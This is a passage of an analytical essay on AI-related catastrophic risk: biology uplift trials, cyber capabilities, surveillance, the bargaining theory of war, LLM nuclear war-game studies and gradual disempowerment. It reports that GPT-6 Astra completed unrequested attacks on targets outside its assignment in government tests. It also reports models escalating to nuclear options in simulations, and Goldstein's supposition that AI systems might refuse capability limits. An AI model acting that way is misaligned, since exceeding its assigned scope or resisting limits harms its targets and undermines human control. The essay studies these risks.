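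### What novices and AI systems can do now

The best evidence on whether AI gives novices dangerous laboratory skills comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that tested skills with both beneficial and harmful uses. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

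In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. The largest gap was on a task that 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the other group. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

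So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one. If AI increased the number of capable people from 1,000 to 1,400, the yearly risk in the table would rise from 0.1% to 0.14%. It could rise further if more people tried because AI help was available.

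Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. On the one task where the researchers could compare them, heavy users of AI did no better than light users. A lack of hands-on skill and not knowing what to ask seem to have held participants back more than a lack of written advice. That may change, since participants had only four hours of training with chatbots and used models that are now more than a year old. No comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by early October 2026. A real attacker would face extra obstacles, though, because the trial provided the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

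Computer attacks need no hands-on skill, and an AI agent can do much of the work itself. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated, the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks grows roughly sixfold in a year. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulated network and without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software or services they rely on.

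These figures, like the real break-ins by AI agents in 2026, suggest that counting only human users can understate the number of possible attackers. Sotos's model allows for this, since *E* can include machines. The figures do not describe the public version of Astra, which has the filters.

OpenAI has responded by restricting access. On 1 September 2026 it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

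Cutting access from a million people to a thousand lowers the yearly risk in the table from 63% to 0.1%, but only if nobody can get the same ability elsewhere. The protection ends when a thief copies the model, users find a way around the refusals, or another developer releases an equally capable model without limits. Until then, the chosen testers can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, but defenders outside the group, such as the staff who protect a small hospital's network, can't use the model.

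None of this evidence shows harm close to Bostrom's threshold. An attack on a hospital network can kill patients, but far fewer than 15% of humanity. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that harmful abilities are spreading quickly in computing, but that mid-2025 models gave novices at most modest help with laboratory work.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two as general solutions. Stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although people can still avoid particularly dangerous lines of research.

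Bostrom suggests that changing enough people's motives to halve the number of willing attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are 100,000 willing attackers, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of five tenfold ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to 100,000. Halving the attackers to 50,000 moves about 0.3 of the way down the top range on a logarithmic scale, so it prevents about 0.3 / 5, or 6%, of the disasters.

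That leaves policing for individuals and global governance for states, including any state that refuses to police its own territory. To show how intensive the policing might have to be, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck, given the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI programs alert "freedom officers" to suspicious activity, and the officers can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate images, can hide identities until an investigation needs them, and monitors the officers too. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

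Such a system would have to be extremely accurate. The million people in the earlier example together make an average of one attempt a year. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the yearly chance of a successful attack falls from 63% to about 1%, or about 10% over ten years. But if the system also wrongly flags 1% of innocent people each year, it flags about 10,000 of them for each real attempt. Monitoring all 8 billion people, not just the million with access, would produce about 80 million false alarms a year.

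Bostrom thinks that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The system in this example produces 10,000 false alarms for every genuine plotter. A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut that to 100, but it would also raise the share of attackers missed from 1% to about 2%.

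A false alarm that leads to an extra background check harms an innocent person far less than one that leads to an arrest. Bostrom mentions a milder policy of denying people under only weak suspicion access to dangerous equipment. He also suggests starting with narrow measures, such as screening staff in certain laboratories. These would leave most people unmonitored, but they work only while the dangerous ability depends on equipment or training that few people have.

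Bostrom accepts that the full remedy could be terrible. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal something better. He claims that the more likely the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to build up policing and global governance, but does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

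The choice is harder because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

Ćirković warns that oppression may also create attackers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance stops 99% of attempts but makes people ten times as likely to attack, the yearly risk from a million people is about 10%, instead of the 1% it would be if people were no more likely to attack. Only a hundredfold increase would cancel the benefit. The example is fictional, so it doesn't show how large the effect is, but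 it is a fair reason not to treat the number of willing attackers as fixed.

Other critics fear that policing strict enough to stop a black ball would also stop useful discovery. Rulers have reasons to suppress inventions that would shift power away from them, and they might develop dangerous weapons themselves to stay in power. A ban on dangerous research can also easily block research that would have produced a defence. Bostrom argues only for the capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and he hopes this capacity would make further research safe. But whoever controls a system that monitors everything can use it to enforce any rules they choose.

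Nielsen asks whether surveillance could instead be designed to protect liberty. He imagines "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic acts while preserving privacy and freedom of research. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet technology companies have done much less harm with such knowledge than he would have expected in 2000. He thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most systems have had little outside oversight. Bostrom suggests structured transparency, which lets an overseer learn one permitted fact from data without seeing the rest. He would also require several independent parties to agree before the system could operate. Neither writer offers a working design. Courts and competitors may also do much to restrain Apple, and a world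 government would not have to face them.

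## Whether rival states are pushed towards war

Most disputes between states end without a war, because fighting destroys things that both sides value. Anyone who claims that AI will push rivals towards war therefore has to explain why the rivals would fail to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. Political scientists mainly explain such failures by private information and commitment problems, both introduced earlier. AI could worsen both, though it could also ease the first.

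### Why some settlement beats fighting

Fearon's 1995 article set out the bargaining model of war. Two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If state A has a 0.6 chance of winning, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, to A and 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3, to state B. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 and leaves the rest to B is at least as good for both as fighting. The range is 0.2 wide because the two sides would together lose 0.2 in a war.

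Unequal strength does not cause war in this model. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would be 0.8 to 1, so A would get a larger share but still have no reason to fight.

The model assumes that the states can divide the stake and that their leaders care about the losses from war. A dictator who expects other people to die in the fighting may count only a small part of those losses, which narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If a leader wants war for its own sake, as some historians believe was the case in 1914, there may be no such settlement.

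### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, while B thinks its own is 0.6. These add up to 1.3, so at least one state is too optimistic. After subtracting the cost of war, A demands at least 0.6 and B at least 0.5. Together they demand at least 1.1, more than there is to divide.

If evidence then convinces both that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, their minimum demands fall to 0.5 and 0.3, and a deal is possible again. Evidence that only narrows the disagreement can also be enough, because a deal exists as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 1.2, which is 1 plus the total cost of war. If A lowered its estimate to 0.65 and B to 0.5, they would still disagree, but their demands would add up to only 0.95.

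Talking may not lead rival states to a peaceful agreement, because each side gains by exaggerating or hiding its private information. For example, if state A tells state B about a flaw it has found in B's air defences, B will repair the flaw.

Better information can therefore prevent a deal when only one side has it. Suppose the two states agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning and B has 0.4, and then A's analysts discover the flaw and correctly raise A's chance to 0.85. A now demands at least 0.75. B doesn't know about the flaw and still demands 0.3. Together they demand 1.05, which is more than the whole, so the deal that was possible before the discovery no longer is.

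### When one side is about to fall behind

States can also fight when they agree about the odds. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose the stake is worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps it for both. One state has a 0.7 chance of winning now but will have only a 0.2 chance in the next period, because its rival is growing stronger. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

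| The declining state's options | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.7 − 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Keep the peace while its odds fall to 0.2 | at most 1 | 0.2 − 0.1 | at most 1.1 |
| Keep the peace under a verified cap that holds its odds at 0.5 | at most 1 | 0.5 − 0.1 | at most 1.4 |

The second row assumes that the rival, once it is stronger, offers only what the declining state could get by fighting. Even if the rival gives up the whole stake in the first period, the declining state does better by attacking. If the declining state could dictate the terms in the second period too, it would get 0.3 in that period, for a total of 1.3 from peace, the same as it expects from war.

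War is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1, or 0.5, to the rising rival, so both sides would still prefer an agreement that gave the declining state 1.4 over the two periods and the rival 0.6. But once the rival is stronger, it can demand 0.9 in the second period whatever it promised in the first. The declining state therefore cannot rely on that promise, just as Hume's farmer could not count on her neighbour's help after his own corn was in.

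A verified cap on the rival's growth solves the problem and can still let the balance of power shift. In this example, peace is at least as good as war for the declining state if its later odds stay at 0.4 or higher. The rival also has a reason to accept the cap at 0.5, because it would get at least 0.6 from peace but 0.5 from war. However, the cap works only if the declining state can check it, and a government can also use inspections to find targets to attack.

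Making war more damaging can help too, but only if the increase is large. Each side's losses would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.4 before the declining state no longer gained by attacking. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage, so the temptation to attack early is strongest against a rival that can't yet retaliate. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent a shift in power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A state that expects to fall behind therefore has a motive for war, but it often finds reasons not to act on it.

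### What AI adds to both problems

AI makes it harder to estimate who would win a war. Goldstein says nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test score into a chance of victory. He is writing about war between humans and AI systems, but two governments comparing each other's AI have the same difficulty. They can photograph a rival's tanks and have seen similar tanks in earlier wars. It is much harder to observe the quality of a rival's software and the skill of the officers who use it, and there are few past wars involving AI to learn from.

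However, two governments that are equally unsure may still estimate similar odds, and their ignorance may make them more cautious. AI could also bring their estimates closer, for instance by helping both to analyse satellite photographs or production records. This makes a deal easier when both sides trust the same evidence, but a secret discovery by one side's AI could have the same effect as the flaw in B's air defences.

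AI could also quickly change a state's odds of winning a war. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine sensors that reveal where a rival's nuclear submarines are, an effective missile defence, and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The first two could leave the rival unable to retaliate, so the leading state would be more likely to win and would suffer less damage. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a state could pull ahead quickly if its AI took over AI research, in the self-improving loop described earlier.

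Nobody is known to have such weapons, and a lead in AI may take years to become a lead in war. Armies have to buy equipment, test it and retrain people, just as factories had to reorganise before they benefited much from electric motors. Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon argues that rational states can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. In the example above, the declining state can tolerate a fall of up to 0.3 in its odds before the next round of bargaining. Sudden jumps are therefore more dangerous than steady progress of the same total size. But a government acts on the fall it expects, so an exaggerated forecast of a rival's progress can do as much damage as real progress.

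Some compromises themselves shift the balance of power. The Golan Heights give whoever holds them a military advantage, so a state that gives up part of them will be weaker in the next negotiation. AI chips pose a similar problem, because a country can use them both to earn money and to strengthen its armed forces. A state that offered chips to a rival in return for restraint elsewhere might cause the shift in power it feared.

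### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They propose that states threaten to sabotage any AI project a rival uses to seek dominance, in order to deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the stand-off in which no nuclear power attacks another because the other would destroy it in return.

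Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would have reason to intervene if a rival were close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A rival that kept control of it could dictate terms to everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. The threatened state could begin with espionage, go on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil the training of a model, and finally bomb the data centres. Because Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, they believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

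They prefer this arrangement to two alternatives. They think states would break a voluntary pause, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because satellites could easily spot the site and China would be more likely to attack it than to wait for American dominance.

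In the bargaining model, sabotage is a substitute for preventive war in which the declining state loses less. Suppose the state loses 0.05 by attempting sabotage, which has a 0.8 chance of keeping its probability of winning a war at 0.7. If we ignore retaliation, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the state would otherwise expect that probability to fall by more than 0.05 / 0.8, or about 0.06. War is worthwhile only if it would fall by more than 0.3. Sabotage could therefore replace some wars, but states would also have a reason to use it against much smaller advances, including ordinary commercial ones.

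Any act of sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but lists military escalation as the first drawback of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce in advance how they would respond to different provocations, and to build data centres far from cities. Distance from cities would save lives in an attack, but it may also make governments more willing to bomb the data centres.

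*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether deterrence would stop AI progress permanently. That objection matters less if the aim is to gain time, because each side would slow the other down and the delay would work like the cap in the calculation for as long as it lasted. But the paper warns that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Missile strikes would then be states' only credible threat, and every dispute over a data centre would carry a risk of open war.

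The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it would almost certainly notice. Under MAIM, a government has to act before the dangerous system exists and distinguish a bid for dominance from a large commercial project. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that states still have to define the thresholds for a response and find ways to monitor one another's projects. Until they do, a state could attack because of a false alarm or fail to stop a project it doesn't know about.

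A state can sabotage a rival's strategic programme without starting a war, as the Stuxnet worm showed when it damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran repaired the damage and carried on, which fits the view that sabotage delays a programme more than it ends one. But Stuxnet was a secret attack on a weaker country, so we can infer little from it about what a nuclear power would do after an attack on a project it considered vital to its survival.

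### AI advice on the decision to go to war

AI could also affect the choice of war or peace more directly. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways today's AI could do this. In automated self-defence, a machine responds to an attack by itself, as when autonomous vessels react to one another or a program strikes back at a hacker. In decision support, AI supplies predictions or recommendations, but a person still decides.

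Decision support is likely to spread sooner, because it fits easily into existing staff work. Erskine and Miller cite reports that companies have tested AI to predict adversaries' attacks. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI entered partnerships to supply their models for American defence or national security work. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state can keep that promise even if its leaders choose from options that an AI system has drafted.

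Erskine and Miller worry most about misplaced trust. People tend to defer to computers, and a chatbot's fluent answer can look like careful judgement even though it is a statistical prediction of the next words. Leaders may then rely too heavily on the advice, or blame the machine for a decision that was theirs. Erskine and Miller base this argument on how people treat computers in general, and did not test leaders or their staffs.

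In the bargaining model, AI advice is dangerous if it makes both sides too optimistic. With the costs used above, no deal is acceptable to both sides if each side's adviser overstates that side's chance of winning by more than 0.1. Advice that made both governments more realistic would reduce the danger. Finding out which is more likely would require studies of real officials with and without AI help. Most of the available experiments instead test what AI models recommend, or what they do when they play the leaders.

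### Simulated crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, set three language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

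On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the one that escalated further generally gained territory. Once a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made the action more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

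Payne reports that at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures may be too high, because he appears to count every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats to attack cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

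No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced defeat by a deadline. Without a deadline, it usually held back and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six out of eight, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (near the top). This fits the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where restraint depends on there being another round. But the deadline may not explain the whole change, because the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. In one, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action".

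The games also illustrate the difference between having information and reasoning well from it. In one game with a deadline, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might hide preparations for a real strike. Gemini still predicted only another threat, and GPT-5.2 then escalated to the brink of all-out war.

Payne's results are poor evidence of how often AI advisers would recommend nuclear war. There were only twenty-one games, and no people played the same game for comparison. The rules also rewarded escalation with territory and gave players no way to negotiate a division of it, so they could not reach the settlement at the centre of the bargaining model. This makes their refusal to make concessions less surprising. The results are better evidence that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another.

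Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, ran a simpler test on eight models and found much less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked each question five times. This produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

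Some of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of such games, still well below the 64% to 86% that Payne reports. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models can't explain the gap in its results. Much of the rest probably comes from Payne's rules and alarming scenarios, and from the way each escalation provoked another.

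The answers in the larger study were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks once and gets a firm recommendation therefore can't know whether asking again would produce the same one. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

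Even the language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate. The 2026 experiment gave the models the same nine-round history and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

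Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their figures can't be used to judge whether the models are more warlike than people. They point to an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared language models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. That game had no nuclear options, and the study dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. Payne's study and the larger study don't cover GPT-6 Astra either.

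The fixed answer choices in the larger study may also have kept the models from offering to cooperate with conditions. Two of the models chose not to cooperate on arms control in about 70% of their answers when the only choices were to cooperate or not. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a small sample of questions with an extra option, "None of the above". On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions in all 14.

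### War between humans and AI systems

In all these experiments, AI systems act on behalf of states. Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a future war between humans and AI systems pursuing their own goals. He assumes that the systems' goals conflict with ours, that they can reason strategically and that they are roughly as powerful as humanity. If they were far more powerful, they would lose very little by fighting and have little reason to bargain.

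Goldstein thinks both causes of war would be unusually strong in this case. Humans and AI systems might analyse evidence so differently that they could not agree on the odds, and they would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from. If the systems kept improving, humans would be the declining side in the commitment problem and would have a motive to attack early. Like the cap in the example, limits on how fast AI capabilities grow would reduce that motive. But an AI system might refuse such limits because they would leave it weaker in every later negotiation.

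Goldstein adds that such a war might be hard to contain. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same, as in the stag hunt. With Goldstein's payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it too. AI systems may have no cities or civilians to protect, so there would be no obvious boundary that each side could expect the other to respect.

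Goldstein suggests creating such lines deliberately, for instance by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also proposes letting them own property and take part in democratic politics, so that they would have more to lose from a war. But these measures could also give AI systems resources to fight with. Whether they would reduce the danger depends on whether humans could stop those resources from causing another sudden shift in power.

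## Whether AI weakens the supports of government and public institutions

Some writers think AI could weaken governments and public institutions without anyone intending it, as companies and officials replace people with it. They argue that states and markets will serve people less once they no longer depend on people. Other writers argue that AI damages the daily work of courts, universities and public offices. People who lose their jobs to AI may also turn to unrest, as English farm workers did in 1830.

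### When states and markets need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their own societies in small steps, without any AI system plotting against them. They start from the fact that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to function. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

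Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they have had a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. Culture was limited in a similar way, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

People therefore influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also because the systems cannot function without them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

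Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away this second kind of influence. A company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers will fear falling behind its rivals. As AI does more of the work, less of the economy's income goes to workers. If AI also runs surveillance and policing, a government has less to fear from protests or mutinies.

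Ideas could also start to spread without appealing to people or benefiting them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The personality did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

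In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little say in what the economy produces or the state does. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### How one loss weakens the other defences

States regulate markets, and voters and public opinion restrain states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these links can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they can pay their bills, but they then depend on the state more than it depends on them.

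Two changes can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. For example, suppose a government that faces no elections grants rights that cost it 10% of its revenue. If it withdrew the rights, citizens would strike and evade taxes, and the government would lose part of the revenue that comes from their work.

| Revenue from citizens' work | Part of it that citizens can withhold | Revenue lost if the government withdraws the rights |
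|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% (AI replaces workers) | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 15% (AI surveillance hinders strikes) | 12% |
| 50% | 15% | 7.5% |

In the first three rows, the government would lose more than 10% if it withdrew the rights, so it keeps them. In the last row, it gains by withdrawing them. An analyst who studied automation and surveillance separately would have concluded in each case that the rights were safe.

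The government in this example cares only about revenue. A government that faces honest elections and independent courts has other reasons to respect rights, even if none of its revenue comes from wages. The dispute is therefore partly about whether elections and courts would survive once governments no longer needed people's work.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not in itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Any claim that people will lose one of these needs its own evidence. The argument that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI is also stronger for some activities than for others. For example, it is stronger for banks, which lose money if they trade more slowly than their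 rivals, than for courts, since a country does not obviously fall behind by keeping human judges.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because people who are losing out may try to stop the technology while they still can.

### The comparison with oil states

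The Intelligence Curse, a collection of online essays, makes a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies might likewise lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, who would then have less bargaining power.

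Some evidence supports the comparison. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites research in which states that get most of their revenue from natural resources are less accountable to their citizens. But cause and effect may partly run the other way, since bad government may keep a country's other industries from developing and leave it dependent on oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that incentives do not determine the outcome and that cultures and institutions are slow to change.

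The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, because those states still need people to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI might do much of that work too. It also fits only a few countries, since most have no leading AI company to tax. The others would be more like countries that import oil. They could lose wage taxes while the profits went abroad, which might leave their governments too poor to do their job.

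*The Intelligence Curse* also borrows an older example from a paper on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and then power spread and economic inequality fell. We can't learn much about modern states from ancient metalworking, but the example is a reason to ask who will be able to afford the most capable AI systems.

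### Damage to how institutions work

An institution can also decay while everyone still wants it to work. Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, define institutions as the shared norms of a field, such as medicine or journalism, as distinct from the hospitals and newspapers that put them into practice. They argue that AI harms these norms in three ways:

- Staff hand over the tasks that would have taught them their trade, so expertise fades.
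- Automated decisions remove the moments when somebody might have stopped to think or object, so institutions adapt less.
- People deal with chatbots instead of with each other, and get less practice at disagreeing and working together.

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their argument, based on the sociology of institutions and the design of AI systems, gives good reasons to expect some harm, but it falls well short of showing that the harm will be fatal or outweigh the benefits.

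Paul Horwitz broadly welcomes their article in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. But he notes that public trust in institutions was falling long before chatbots, and suggests that AI may be speeding up an existing decline. He also discusses a reply that Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, drafted with the help of the chatbot Claude. Perlman asks what we should compare AI with, since many people with a legal problem can't get a lawyer, and their alternative to an imperfect chatbot is often no help at all.

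Both sides could be right, because the benefits and the harm may fall on different people at different times. A tenant who uses a chatbot to write a decent letter to her landlord benefits immediately. If law firms stop training beginners because AI does their work, clients may not notice the shortage of experienced lawyers for ten or twenty years.

### Taking part, appealing and choosing a supplier

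Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe more specific ways AI could harm government. They treat government as a loop in which citizens make demands, officials process them, and citizens challenge the resulting decisions.

The first stage depends on effort, because the time it takes to write a comment on a proposed rule keeps the number of comments low enough for officials to read. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections to answer them. AI lets one person produce thousands of such requests, each worded differently. Suppose an office can read 1,000 submissions a day and receives 900. If submissions rise by a third to 1,200, the backlog grows by 200 a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days.

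Filtering out automated comments does not fully solve the problem. Suppose 90,000 out of 100,000 comments come from automated campaigns, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. Officials would still receive 4,500 automated comments along with 9,500 genuine ones, and they would not see the other 500 genuine comments. Many people will also use AI to help write genuine comments, which makes these harder to distinguish from automated ones. Fees and complicated forms would reduce the volume, but mostly by deterring people with less money or time. Training AI models to behave better would not help much either, because each automated comment can be polite and accurate.

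A better answer may be to change how citizens take part. In 2024, Taiwan brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. An AI program combined their proposals the same day. Parliament then passed a law with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The fall is stronger evidence about the law than about the assembly. Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the draft, was also Taiwan's digital minister at the time. Still, nobody can flood a panel if the organisers pick its members at random and identify them.

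Citizens also need to be able to challenge a decision. A court can question an official under oath, but an AI model's explanation of its decision may not match the process that produced it. Volume is also a problem. If a system decides a million benefit claims and gets 1% of them wrong, 10,000 people have grounds to appeal, and trade secrets may keep their lawyers from examining the system. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that officials can also hide their reasons or act on a hunch. They want public bodies to record what each system received, which version ran and what it produced. Requiring these records could make a system's decisions easier to check than a caseworker's.

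Governments that buy AI also come to depend on its suppliers. A foreign government could cut off the supply of chips, a cloud company could refuse service, or a developer could change what its model will do. A developer can influence a government even without making a threat, because its choices about which topics are acceptable are built into the product. If a ministry uses a model to summarise public comments, for example, those choices affect which arguments the minister sees, although voters had no say in them.

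Governments can reduce this dependence by changing the settings, buying from several suppliers, or running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. They would still need chips and skilled staff, and someone would have to decide whose values to build in.

### Whether AI can out-argue people

Democracy also depends on how citizens form their opinions. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire to save their vote for November. The trick was crude and investigators could trace it, but AI that changes people's minds through conversation would be harder for democracies to deal with.

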